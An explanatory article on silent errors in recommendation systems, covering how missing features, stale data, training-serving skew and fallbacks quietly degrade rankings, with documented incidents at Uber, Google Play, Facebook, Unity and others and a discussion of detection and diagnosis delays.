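# Silent errors in recommendation systems: why they last for weeks and how they are found

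## What a recommender does and what counts as a silent error

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that picks and orders items or advice for a person, usually by predicting what that person will choose or need. Shops use recommenders to fill rows of products, and social networks use them to order posts. Less obviously, Instagram uses machine-learned rankings to determine which comments appear in the feed, which notifications count as important and whom a user might want to tag, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

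A recommender can break while it keeps running. People still receive a full list of real products at the usual speed, but the list is worse than the recommender's builders intended. If no alarm goes off, the error is silent. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich considers this problem more common in machine learning than in other software, because a model with a bad input tends to keep giving reasonable answers that get worse only gradually.

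### From a request to a list

Suppose a shopper who bought a tent last week opens the home page of an online shop. The shop has logged what she viewed, clicked and bought, and its servers turn those logs into features. A feature is one input value that the model uses, such as her last purchase, the price of a product, or the number of days since that product joined the catalogue. Social feeds use similar inputs. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes the inputs for Explore, Instagram's page of suggested photos and videos. They include the time a user has recently spent on posts by the same author and the number of people who have already seen a post.

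A large shop has too many products to examine each one closely for each visitor, so its recommender works in stages. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) describes a first stage, candidate retrieval, in which a fast model selects a small set from the whole catalogue of perhaps millions of products. A slower, more exact model then ranks that set. Meta says that in Explore, retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, an early ranking keeps the top 100, and a late ranking puts those in their final order. The early ranking uses a "two-tower" neural network. One half turns what is known about the user into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for each post, and the posts whose numbers are most similar to the user's move on to the late ranking.

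What the late ranking predicts is behaviour: the chance that this user will like a post, save it, watch more than 95% of a video or click "Not Interested". X, which publishes code for its For You feed, lists fifteen such probabilities and combines them into one number:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001 for these actions scores 0.15. Another post is more likely to get a like (0.20), but it is less likely to get a reply (0.01) and more likely to get a block (0.004), so it scores 0.05 and appears further down.

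Recommenders also apply rules before and after the model runs. X removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts before scoring, and afterwards lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly. A final stage, re-ranking, may add business aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation as examples. Canva, an online design tool, recommends templates to its users. After the model returns its results, Canva's servers drop duplicates and items with invalid identifiers or broken images, and may withhold paid templates from people on free accounts, according to the company's *Recommender systems*.

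By now the tent buyer's row may have only eight products for its twelve places. The shop fills the empty places from a fallback list, such as its current bestsellers, so the row looks as full as any other. Canva's fallback for its template page uses what is popular for the user's location, language and device and the time of year. For another feature, Canva prefers to hide the row when the model produces no recommendations.

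### Old logs, live requests and late feedback

The ranking model is trained in a separate process, typically on historical exposure logs, which are records of what the system showed people, from which the model learns how they responded (*All Roads Lead to Rome*, 2024). A shop therefore runs two pipelines. One processes past logs in bulk to produce a model, and the other computes features for each visitor on the spot and passes them to the finished model. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) draw the two as branches that share their data-cleaning and feature-generation steps. When the branches compute a feature differently, engineers call this training-serving skew. Zinkevich uses the term more broadly, for any gap between a model's performance in training and in live use.

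The system then treats a click as a sign that the recommendation was good, and the absence of a click as a sign that it was bad. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) puts the wait for a click at seconds for a suggested video or an account to follow, but feedback on other kinds of item can take hours, days or even weeks. Zinkevich points out that people click the top item more often simply because it is at the top, so a model that trains on raw clicks will overrate whatever the old system put there. Since today's clicks become part of tomorrow's training logs, a bad list can affect the next model too.

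Teams summarise this feedback in outcome metrics, such as click rate, purchases and return visits, which measure what users do after a recommendation. They can calculate these metrics for the whole service or for a slice, a subset of traffic such as one city, app version or product category. The overall figure can differ greatly from the figure for a slice. Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate this with a model that predicts taxi tips in New York. It isn't a recommender, but the same arithmetic applies. If the model is right on 80% of 100 trips in the Financial District and 50% of 500 trips in Midtown, its overall accuracy is 55%, which is close to its accuracy in Midtown but far below its accuracy in the Financial District.

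### What makes an error silent

A silent error is a fault that makes a system's output worse than intended but doesn't stop the system, make the output invalid in form, or set off an alarm. Suppose that, for the two posts above, the system fails to load the user's record of past blocks and substitutes a blank. The model then predicts a 0.001 risk of a block for both posts. The second post's score rises from 0.05 to 0.20, which moves it above the first. No value in the calculation is out of range, and the feed arrives complete and on time.

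Ordinary monitoring catches other failures. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers watch live services, recommends four basic measurements: latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how close the machines are to their limits). A crash increases errors, an overloaded model increases latency, and a count of returned items reveals an empty page. The chapter also counts wrong content as an error, even when the server returns a success code. It says engineers can catch outright failures by counting failed requests where traffic enters, but need end-to-end tests to find wrong content.

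Canva similarly divides its own problems into failures to respond, empty results and irrelevant results. It considers irrelevant results worse for the user than an empty space. Only irrelevant results pass an automated check for a prompt, non-empty answer.

Whether an error is silent depends on which alarms a team has installed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher about AI systems in general, defines a failure as invisible with respect to a set of measurements if every one of them stays within its normal range. Some such failures would show up if the team added a known kind of check, and others would escape any check on the signals available. This definition is useful, but the preprint's scale of detectability is less useful here. It reserves "silent" for failures that people discover only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to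 months later, which would make it true by definition that silent errors last for weeks. It is better to call an error silent when it triggers no alarm and to measure the delay separately. A fault that triggers no alarm then still counts as silent even if a customer reports it within the hour.

### Look-alikes

The words "worse than intended" are essential to the definition because recommendations can look bad, or clicks can fall, for several other reasons while the system works exactly as its builders intended.

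One is a badly chosen goal. Zinkevich imagines someone who searches an app store for free games and finds a joke app near the top. If the store trained its model to maximise installs, and people do install the joke app, the model has made no mistake by that measure. Adding a feature that marks joke apps will not help, because the model has no error to correct. The remedy is to change the objective, the number that the model is trained to raise.

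Drift is any change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or outcomes, whatever its cause, and much of it reflects real changes in what people do. Shankar and Parameswaran use a taxi example to separate two forms, writing X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. On New Year's Eve more rides start near Times Square, so P(X), the mix of inputs, shifts, although the same ride still earns the same tip. In a recession the rides stay the same but riders tip less, so P(Y|X), the outcome to expect from a given input, shifts. Neither shift comes from a fault in the system. But a software fault that blanks out or garbles a feature also changes the mix of inputs, and on a chart of that feature it can look like a real change in behavior.

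Manipulation is harder to classify because the recommender again runs as designed, but on material that someone has prepared to mislead it. Sellers and authors work out which signals the ranking rewards and change their items to match. Zinkevich compares spam filtering to war and advises keeping the filtering separate from the ranking of honest content.

Unlike all of these, a silent error involves a fault that can be repaired. If it were repaired and nothing else changed, the same shopper with the same history would get the list the builders intended. The categories can still overlap. Suppose tastes change, the shop's model falls behind, and the click rate drops. If no one planned to retrain the model, this is drift and perhaps poor planning. If the shop planned to retrain it every night but the job has been failing unnoticed since spring, the drop is the result of a silent error.

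### Four dates and two delays

The history of such an error can be described with four dates. In the shop with the tent buyer, an engineer might rename the product category "camping" to "outdoor". The job that computes each shopper's favourite category handles only the old name, so it leaves the feature blank for every shopper whose favourite category is camping.

| Date | What it marks | Invented example |
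|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | The change or breakdown that causes the error | 3 March: the engineer renames the category |
| First effect | The first recommendations that come out worse | 9 March: the weekly job runs and writes the blanks |
| Noticed | Someone, or some check, registers that something is wrong | 30 March: an employee wonders why campers see only bestsellers |
| Fixed | Users get the intended output again | 4 April: the corrected job goes live |

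Detection delay is the time from the first effect until someone notices it, here 21 days. The six days before the first effect do not count because no shopper received a worse list. Diagnosis delay is the time from noticing the error to finding its cause. If an engineer traces the blanks to the new name on 2 April, the diagnosis delay is three days. The split follows a distinction in Google's monitoring chapter, according to which any monitoring system should show both what is broken and why. A long detection delay calls for more or better alarms, while a long diagnosis delay calls for better records of what changed.

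The four dates do not include when the cause was found. If an account of an incident omits that date, the time from noticing the error to fixing it, five days in the example, is an upper limit on the diagnosis delay. This limit does not hold when a team restores the old version first and investigates afterwards. Canva, for instance, generally prefers to roll back when a model causes trouble in live use.

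The date of first effect is often the least certain of the four. A table that stops updating does little harm on the first day and more each week, so there may be no specific day when the recommendations turned bad. Other faults have no effect at first. An error in the fallback list, for example, affects no one until a row has too few items.

### Where to look

Four approaches to finding these errors differ mainly in what they check. One is to check the data before the model uses it. Zinkevich recommends that teams track statistics of their data and occasionally inspect it by hand. Another is to track what users do, since worse recommendations should eventually reduce clicks, purchases or return visits. A third is to judge the recommendations themselves. In *MOSS*, a monitoring system at the American retailer Target, a large language model scores whether each product makes sense in its place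 (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The last is to test every new model or piece of code before release and hold back any that fall short, as Canva may do when a model misses a threshold on its validation data.

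## The faults that produce plausible but wrong recommendations

Most silent errors begin when one part of a recommender stops supplying what it should and the software substitutes something else, such as a default value, an old copy or a list of bestsellers. Because the substitute has the same form as what it replaces, the ranking still runs and the shopper still gets a full row of recommendations. Some faults involve no substitute, and a program runs on time but produces a wrong number in the expected format.

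### A missing feature becomes a default value

A ranking model needs a number for every feature on every request. If the server cannot find one, it usually fills in a default, often zero. Suppose the shop with the tent buyer ranks products by two features, each between 0 and 1. "Match" measures how well a product fits the shopper's history, and "popularity" measures how well it sells across all shoppers.

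score = 0.6 × match + 0.4 × popularity

One morning the service that computes match goes down, and the server fills in 0 for every product and every shopper.

| Product | Match | Popularity | Normal score | Score with match at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping bag | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 (first) | 0.12 (second) |
| Camping stove | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 (second) | 0.08 (third) |
| Phone charger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 (third) | 0.36 (first) |

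The phone charger moves from last place to first. If scores in this shop normally lie between 0.05 and 0.95, all three new scores pass a range check. The match values of 0 pass as well, since a visitor with no history normally has a match of 0. Everyone now gets products in order of popularity, which is a sensible way to fill a home page, so an employee who glances at it has little reason to suspect a fault.

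A chart of average scores would reveal this failure, because the average for the three products falls from 0.55 to 0.19. A default of 0.6, the average match of the three products, would hide it. The scores would become 0.48, 0.44 and 0.72, so the charger would still come first, but the average score would be 0.55, as it was before the failure. In a linear formula, any constant produces the same wrong order because it adds the same amount to every score, so the choice of constant affects only how easy the fault is to notice. In a neural network, where features interact, the choice can also affect the order.

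Sometimes only part of the traffic gets the default. Zinkevich gives the example of a feature that has a value in 90% of cases until a code change reduces this to 60%. The lists get worse only in the cases where the value is now missing.

A default can also be harder to recognise than a zero. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the early ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. To save time, the ranker looks up each video's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, in a table that another process fills in advance. When the table has no entry for a video, the storage software by default returns whatever embedding is in the first position it checks. The model cannot distinguish this from a correct result, and the wrong embedding may inflate the scores of new videos. Meta's engineers changed the lookup to return zeros and a flag marking the entry as missing.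 The model then represents the video by its author alone.

The older Reels system gave any video missing from its lookup table a fixed negative score, which left it effectively unranked. Overall, 96% of items received a prediction, but for videos less than 15 minutes old, the lookup succeeded only 10–20% of the time. Meta's engineers knew about this limitation, but an accidental gap in the table would have looked much the same to users, because older videos would have taken the places of the missing ones.

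### A refresh job stops and old data stays in use

Shops and social networks compute many features in batch jobs, which run every few hours or every night and write their results to a data store that the live servers read. If a job fails, the last successful results usually stay in the data store, and the servers keep reading them at the same speed and in the same format.

*TwERC* (Cai, Prabakar and colleagues, 2023) describes two jobs at Twitter that selected candidate ads for users in advance, one every three hours and the other every six. Any failure in these jobs "will result in stale recommendations but will not cause serving failures", which the paper presents as a strength. The same passage reports that running the jobs more often improved product metrics because the candidates were fresher. A missed run therefore made recommendations worse, even though no request failed.

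These faults affect some users more than others. Shankar and Parameswaran describe an organisation whose app relies on about 20 prediction models that share the same data (they altered some details for confidentiality). The job that computes user features had not run successfully for weeks. For long-standing users, the models used old values, many of which were probably still close to the truth. New users had no old values, and the models performed poorly for them.

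Stale data can also hide missing data. DoorDash, a food delivery company, found that most of the feature values its servers had used in live predictions came from what a customer had done two to three days earlier, whereas its training data assumed a delay of one day. DoorDash attributes values more than four days old to old entries that remain in its feature store. These entries lower the rate of missing values, which makes the data look more complete than it would without them.

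A job can run on schedule and still replace newer data with older data. In the earlier Reels system, one process added embeddings for new videos within about five minutes, while another replaced the full table every hour. The hourly table came from a source that lagged by several hours, so each replacement overwrote fresh embeddings with older ones. Na and colleagues describe a regular drop in how recent the recommended videos were, which a check that the hourly job had finished would not have caught.

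### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew can arise even when every job runs on time. The training and live versions of a feature differ, but both are valid numbers, so the model returns probabilities that look ordinary but are less accurate than they should be.

Duplicate code causes skew when an engineer changes how the training pipeline computes a feature but not how the live one does. Zinkevich advises teams to share code between the two pipelines wherever possible and to avoid writing them in different programming languages, because that makes sharing almost impossible. Lookup tables also cause skew when their values change between serving and training. For example, a post may have three comments when the server ranks it and forty by the time the training job looks up the number.

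Timing errors can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the tent buyer opens the shop at 10:00, clicks a sleeping bag at 10:01 and views five more by 10:15. That night the training job computes the feature "sleeping bags viewed today" and gets six. The correct value was zero, because the shop had to choose what to show her at 10:00. The model learns that shoppers with a high count click on sleeping bags, but in live use the count is still zero when the shop needs the prediction. Engineers call this future leakage. According to *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026), it is the most harmful form of skew, because it inflates offline test results and the gains do not carry over to live use.

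A cut-off time doesn't fully solve the problem. *USDB* (2026), a paper on the storage system at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reports that records of user behaviour arrive out of order there and that signals about long videos may arrive minutes or hours late. Suppose the shopper watched a product video at 9:50 but the record reached the logs at 10:20. A training job that keeps every event from before 10:00 includes the video, although the live server did not have the record at 10:00. ByteDance therefore also tracks which records the live server had.

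ByteDance's engineers often find that a model's AUC improves greatly in offline training, but the model then does worse in a live test. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random item the user engaged with above a random item the user did not. The engineers name mismatched behaviour histories as a primary cause of this discrepancy.

Pinterest had a similar problem with a new model for predicting purchases and other conversions after an ad. Sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), a third-party summary of the company's account, reports that the model kept winning offline but not in live tests, and gives two causes. One was that the two halves of a two-tower model were using embeddings from different versions. The other was that the model had learned to rely on features in the training logs that were missing from the live system, because Pinterest had never connected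 whole families of useful features to the pipeline that produces embeddings for early ranking.

Na and colleagues compared the prediction error of a Reels model in training with its error in live use during the same period. The live error was 12.11% higher when the model predicted which videos the later ranking stages would select, and 5.24% higher when it predicted reshares. After the engineers made training and live ranking read embeddings from the same table, the gaps fell to 1.64% and 3.42%. The engineers attribute the remaining gaps partly to rounding, because the live system stores the numbers less precisely.

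A common remedy is to save the features that the live server used and train on those. YouTube's home page switched to this method, and Zinkevich reports significantly better quality and simpler code. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes an industrial system in which this method made live and training features over 99% consistent. The drawback is the storage needed to include a long behaviour history in every training example. ByteDance saves only the most recent actions and the relevant timestamps, and reconstructs the rest.

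Teams can also look for skew directly by scoring the same examples in both environments. The scores should be identical, so a difference probably means an engineering error. LinkedIn did this with logged feed sessions and found "numerous online-stack bugs" (bugs in the live software), according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

Neither method ensures that the live value is right. If the server fills in zero for match, the log records zero and the next model trains on it, so the two environments use the same wrong value. Stale values can persist in the same way. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that shared code and correct cut-off times do not measure how old the live value is.

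### A value changes its meaning

A feature can keep its name and format while its meaning changes. For example, an engineer on another team might switch to a new data supplier or change what the app logs. The model then applies what it learned about the old values to the new ones.

Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate this with their taxi model. An engineer switches to a better maps service, which returns distances in kilometres instead of miles. A five-mile trip now appears as about eight miles, which is also a normal length for a taxi ride, so no single value looks wrong. The only sign is that all the distances increase at once. A recommender that uses the distance to a restaurant or a shop could fail in the same way.

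A fault in the product can also change what its logs mean. In the organisation with the 20 models, a release of the app shipped without working audio. Users could not engage normally with the content, and the app accurately recorded their lack of engagement. But a skipped video no longer meant that the user disliked it, so a model trained on these records would learn the wrong preferences.

The team noticed some signs of the audio fault. Model accuracy dropped, and most of the checks for changed distributions raised an alert, but the fixed rules, such as a ban on negative values, did not detect it. The many alerts did not show where the problem was. An engineer found it after a diagnostic tool gave its highest error scores to sound-related features, such as the number of times users pressed the sound button.

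### Errors in candidates, rules and padding

Even with correct features, a recommender can rank the wrong set of items. Large recommenders often combine candidates from several sources, and a calculation error in one source affects only the items it supplies. Twitter's ad system took up to 20% of its candidates from each of the two batch jobs and the rest from a fast ranking model. If one job had calculated similarity wrongly, the later ranking would probably have discarded many of its poor candidates and used ads from the other sources. The result would have been a reasonable set of ads that lacked some of the best ones, which is difficult to notice because nobody can see an ad the system failed to select. Nesen and colleagues report that an error in the statistics of one such source at Target affected a few categories of rarely viewed products.

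The ranking can also be correct while a rule that should apply to it has stopped working. Suppose the shop removes every product on a safety recall list. One night the list fails to load, and the program treats it as empty. The rule still runs but removes nothing, and a recalled camping stove returns to the row. A demotion rule can fail in a similar way. Suppose the shop halves the score of products that customers often return. If the data on returns goes missing, a product that should drop from 0.70 to 0.35 stays at 0.70, and the error is hard to notice because both are ordinary scores.

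Twitter needed a rule of this kind because it selected ads hours in advance. Advertisers might change their target audience or use up their budgets before the ads were shown, so the live servers checked each ad again. Without that check, the page would have contained real ads in a sensible order, but some would have reached people the advertiser had excluded.

The opposite mistake is to apply a rule where it doesn't belong. Zinkevich describes how engineers at Google Plus, Google's former social network, copied the data pipeline of a page called What's Hot to build another called Stream. What's Hot was for fresh posts, so its pipeline dropped older ones. Older posts still mattered in Stream, but the copied pipeline dropped them too. The remaining posts were all valid, so nothing in the output showed that others were missing.

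Backfill, the practice of padding a list that is too short, hides the loss of products from a recommendation source. If a fault makes the main source supply three products for the tent buyer's row instead of eight, bestsellers fill nine of the twelve places instead of four. The row still has twelve real products, and the relevant ones may still come first. The padding can also be wrong, as when Target's backfill added adult novels to recommendations for a children's book.

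### Hardware that miscomputes

In all the faults so far, the computer does what its program tells it to do. In July 2025, Meta described a different kind of fault, called silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong answer to a calculation and leaves no trace of an error. The cause is often a defect in the chip. In the toy ranking, such an error might change the phone charger's score from 0.42 to 0.67, just enough to put it ahead of the sleeping bag.

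Meta puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. The industry had reduced the rate of random bit flips, which engineers worried about earlier, to one per million. The new faults are hard to reproduce because they depend on the data in the calculation as well as on the chip's voltage, temperature and age. A chip may start to fail its tests only after months of use.

If the chip produces an invalid number during training, the error spreads through later calculations and can stop the whole cluster of machines. Engineers notice this, although they may struggle to find the source. If the wrong value is within the normal range, the other machines use it as if it were correct. Training then appears to progress while the model fails to improve, and the effects can take weeks or months to become visible.

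In live use, one faulty device can affect thousands of people. Meta names recommendation engines among the systems at risk and warns that corrupted results can bypass privacy and integrity policies. It describes no specific case of a recommender failing this way, so it is unclear how often users get worse lists as a result. An average over all traffic would be a poor way to find out, because if a shop spreads its requests evenly over a thousand machines, one faulty machine handles only about 0.1% of lists.

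Meta uses three tools to find these faults. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers all of them every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that went bad just after its test could return wrong results for more than six weeks if no other tool caught it. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers all machines within days. Hardware Sentinel looks for patterns in software errors that point to a particular processor core, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

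### How fallbacks turn loud failures into quiet ones

Many of these faults are silent because the measures engineers added to protect users from small failures also remove the signals that would prompt a repair. When a feature is missing, for example, the system substitutes a default value and the request succeeds, so the error count does not rise and no one investigates. A cache lets the servers continue after a refresh job has failed, and backfill adds items to a list that would otherwise be visibly short.

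Fallbacks are still useful. A shopper who would probably leave an empty home page can buy something if it shows bestsellers instead. Fallbacks also give engineers time to make repairs. Most of Canva's engineers are in Australia, and its traffic typically peaks while they are asleep. An on-call engineer who can't repair a model at night can switch it off and show generic recommendations instead. Canva gives every model a separate switch, so turning one off doesn't affect the others.

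Canva's view that irrelevant results are worse than none limits this defence of fallbacks but doesn't overturn it. A fallback is easiest to defend when the page needs some content and the substitute suits nearly everyone. Popular templates are relevant to most people who visit a template page, but adult novels are not relevant beside a children's book, and an optional row of them could be left out. Even a suitable fallback should be temporary, because if the engineer at Canva forgot to switch the model back on, every visitor would keep getting generic recommendations and no request would fail.

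The better solution is to keep the fallback and record each time the system uses it. The flag that Meta's engineers added to the Reels lookup does this for missing embeddings. For the shop, a more complete record might look like this, with invented figures:

| What the system falls back on | What to log | What would point to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A default value | Whether the value is real or filled in, and the reason | The server fills in match for 100% of shoppers instead of the usual 5% |
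| Old data | The time of the latest event that the value reflects | The latest purchase in the feature store is nine days old |
| Backfill or a fallback list | The source of every item | Bestsellers fill nine places instead of four |
| An empty list of exclusions | How many items the rule checked and removed | The recall rule removes nothing, after weeks of about 40 removals a day |
| A model that someone switched off | The time of the switch and the person responsible | The model has been off since Tuesday |

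The log should record why a default was used, because a blank history is normal for a new visitor but a fault for a regular customer. It should also record when the underlying event happened, since the time a job last wrote the data can be misleading. In the old Reels system, the hourly job had always written its table recently, but the contents were hours old.

Some use of fallbacks is normal, because the shop will always have new visitors without a history and rows that need padding. If each fallback triggered an alert, the engineers would soon start ignoring the alerts. An alarm should instead respond to a change in how often fallbacks occur.

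This kind of log records only faults in which the system uses a substitute. When a maps service changes from miles to kilometres, or a processor adds two numbers incorrectly, the system doesn't use a fallback, so the log records nothing. It also misses calculation errors in a candidate source and most training-serving skew. To find these faults, a team has to compare the values or the recommendations with an independent idea of what they should be.

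## How long documented errors lasted

Published accounts of silent errors rarely include all four dates. A company may say when its engineers noticed a fault but not when it began, or how long a table went without an update but not who found out. These gaps make durations hard to compare, because an error that lasted five months may have gone unnoticed the whole time, or engineers may have spent all five months searching for its cause.

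### Errors that nobody noticed

Uber's *D3* (2023) describes an error in fare data that a data scientist found by hand after 45 days. Uber builds its fares from components such as surge pricing and tolls, and one component was missing from an important fares dataset for 10% of sessions in key US cities because an experiment in the app had started to log fares differently. Uber trains its pricing models on how riders respond to these components. The models are not recommenders, but they also learn from logged behaviour.

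Any wrong prices went undetected for at most 45 days, because the missing values could affect fares only once Uber had trained a model on them, and Uber does not say when that happened. Other effects may have come sooner, because managers judge the health of the market by the share of sessions with a given fare component, and that share would have been wrong from the first day. Uber also does not say when it repaired the data or how long its staff took to trace the gap to the experiment, so only the detection delay is documented.

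Uber estimated the harm by simulation. Its data scientists copy the corruption from real incidents into test data and measure how the pricing model responds. When they corrupted a fare component in 30% of sessions, incremental gross bookings, a measure of additional sales, fell by 0.23%. Uber says that a gap in 10% of sessions across major US cities would cost millions of dollars in revenue over 45 days. It does not report a measured loss from the actual incident.

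The incident fits a wider pattern at Uber. The company reviewed its data incidents from 2022 and found that partial losses of data took, on average, five times as long to detect as losses of a whole dataset, which usually happened because a job or a server had failed. Uber built D3, an automatic data monitor, to find partial losses sooner.

A table at Google Play, Google's app store, once went six months without an update. Zinkevich reports that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%, but he does not say when this happened, why the updates stopped or who noticed. He gives it as an example of how engineers occasionally discover that a table is months old, and that simply refreshing it improves results more than any other launch that quarter.

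The 2% is better evidence of harm than Uber's simulation because it reflects what real users did once the data was current again. The loss was not 2% for the whole six months, however, because a stale table does more harm as it ages. If the loss grew steadily from zero to 2%, it averaged about 1% over the period. The detection delay was also somewhat shorter than six months, since the first effect came after the last update. Zinkevich says Google Play's search model can do harm in under a month if nobody updates it. If the table aged at a similar rate, users got worse results for at least five of the six months.

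At the organisation with about 20 prediction models, the user-feature job had not run successfully for weeks when a drop in model accuracy revealed the problem. Each model takes around 10,000 features, so the team could not tell from the drop where to look. Shankar and Parameswaran describe how a diagnostic tool narrowed the search. It first showed that a growing share of the user features was blank. When the team looked at a single region, such as the United States, the tool also showed that the values had stopped changing. Both signs suggested that the job had stopped.

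The models did worst for people who had recently signed up, so accuracy would have fallen gradually as newcomers made up more of the traffic. That may be why the fault lasted for weeks before anyone noticed it. Shankar and Parameswaran give no dates, so the duration can't be stated more exactly.

Many hospitals use clinical decision support systems, which show doctors alerts and advice about a patient's treatment. Like consumer recommenders, these systems select advice for a person from stored data. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One closely resembles the error in the invented shop, where an engineer renames "camping" to "outdoor". An internal identifier for amiodarone, a heart drug, changed in another system, so an alert about monitoring the thyroid function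 of patients on the drug stopped working, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMIOs Report Frequent Clinical Decision Support Tool Malfunctions, Survey Finds*.

That alert was for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, and the fault affected those who started the drug after the change. The fault could therefore have existed for up to a year before it caused a missed alert, and even a daily check would have found nothing during that time.

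In the second case, an alert about lead screening for children stopped appearing because someone had accidentally edited a rule. The other two faults produced alerts that should not have appeared. A software upgrade caused many of them, and an error in an external drug classification led the system to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one. Doctors can complain about an unnecessary alert because they see it, but they have nothing to react to when an alert is missing. Wright and colleagues conclude that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect, and that malfunctions "often persist for long periods".

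They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the executives who oversee clinical software. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* reports that 27 of them (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and that two-thirds experienced one at least once a year. The sample is small, and executives who remembered a malfunction may have been more willing to answer. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the Boston hospital was unusual. The true rate could be higher, because the executives could report only faults that someone had found.

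### Errors that people noticed but could not explain

Facebook engineers could see for months that something was wrong before they could stop it. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) draws on an internal report about a bug that entered the system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. That month, engineers saw a sudden surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed normally demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation, showing them to fewer people, but it was distributing them widely. It also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

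The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the ranking on 11 March 2022. They had first noticed the problem in October, 131 to 161 days earlier, depending on the exact day. The Verge does not report when they found the cause, so diagnosis took at most that long. But Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) quotes a statement from Meta, Facebook's owner, that engineers "quickly applied fixes" once they had found the cause. If so, diagnosis took nearly all of that time.

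Uber took up to 45 days to notice its problem. Facebook's engineers apparently noticed theirs soon after the surge began but took up to five months to find the cause, so the error was hardly silent from October onwards.

The detection delay at Facebook is short if measured from October 2021, when the bug's effects became "noticeable" according to the internal report. If the bug had smaller effects on rankings between 2019 and October 2021, the delay could be two years or more.

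The amount of harm is disputed. According to the internal report, the failure exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". The Verge first wrote that it raised views by as much as 30%, then clarified that this figure applied to accounts Facebook had designated as repeat misinformation offenders. Meta told Protocol that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. It said the bug affected only a very small number of views because most posts are not eligible for demotion, and that other protections, such as fact-checking labels and the removal of violating posts, continued to work. A spokesperson also told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies five times, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics.

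Both accounts could be true. Half of all views may have passed through a ranking process in which demotion could fail, while only a small share of the posts needed to be demoted. Facebook did rate the incident as serious, at the second-highest of its emergency levels. Outsiders could not check either account. Protocol points out that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts on Facebook, to new users. Meta's regular reports on rule violations would not help much, because a rise in violent posts could also have come from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

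More complete dates are available for three bugs in Claude, an AI assistant rather than a recommender. Like the bugs in recommenders, they made the output worse while the service kept running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. At first, the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

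The first bug began on 5 August. It sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began to release a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and the fix reached the last platform on 18 September. By then the company had also found two other bugs, which came from releases on 25 and 26 August. It withdrew one of those releases on 2 September and the other in steps from 4 September.

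How the 30 days divide between detection and diagnosis depends on whether detection means that users noticed the bug or that the company recognised a fault. If the early complaints were about the first bug, some users noticed it within days, and most of the 30 days were diagnosis delay. The company took about three weeks to recognise that it had a fault, then little more than a week to diagnose it. The bugs overlapped, which made the search harder because users on different platforms had different problems at different times.

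Online shops may learn of errors from their customers in the same way. Fullstory, which sells software for monitoring customer behaviour and so has a commercial interest in the results, published a survey of 573 US professionals. Among firms that had an error in their AI personalisation in the previous 12 months, 75% had discovered one through complaints or negative feedback. Fullstory also says that 32% of firms hear about errors from a customer, 34% wait for a system to flag them and 22% catch them in their own behavioural data.

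Fullstory does not explain why the two figures for complaints, 75% and 32%, are so far apart. The 75% may include every firm that has ever learned of an error from a complaint, and the 32% only those that usually do. Fullstory's examples of errors include recommending a product that the customer has already bought, which can result from poor design as well as from a fault. The survey therefore suggests that firms commonly learn of errors from complaints, but it does not show how many silent errors customers find, or how quickly.

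### Damage that outlasts the repair

Unity makes software for building video games and runs a service that places ads in them. It targets the ads with a tool called Audience Pinpointer. Ad targeting is similar to recommendation, although advertisers pay for the result and players do not ask for it. In May 2022, Unity told investors that a fault in its platform had made the tool less accurate (*Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks*, 2022). It also said that it had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

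Unity does not say when either problem began or who discovered it. The first sign in its account is the revenue of the division that includes advertising, which was strong in January but slowed significantly in February and March. Unity attributed the slowdown mostly to its own faults because it considered the market healthy.

Unity's repair had several stages, unlike the refresh of Google Play's table. The company said it had to rebuild its data, train and improve its models, and then wait for customers to increase their use of the service. Bad records continue to affect a model trained on them even after they are deleted. Suppose a fault at the tent shop had recorded thousands of false purchases of phone chargers. After the shop removed those purchases from its logs, the current model would still recommend chargers too often until the shop trained a new one.

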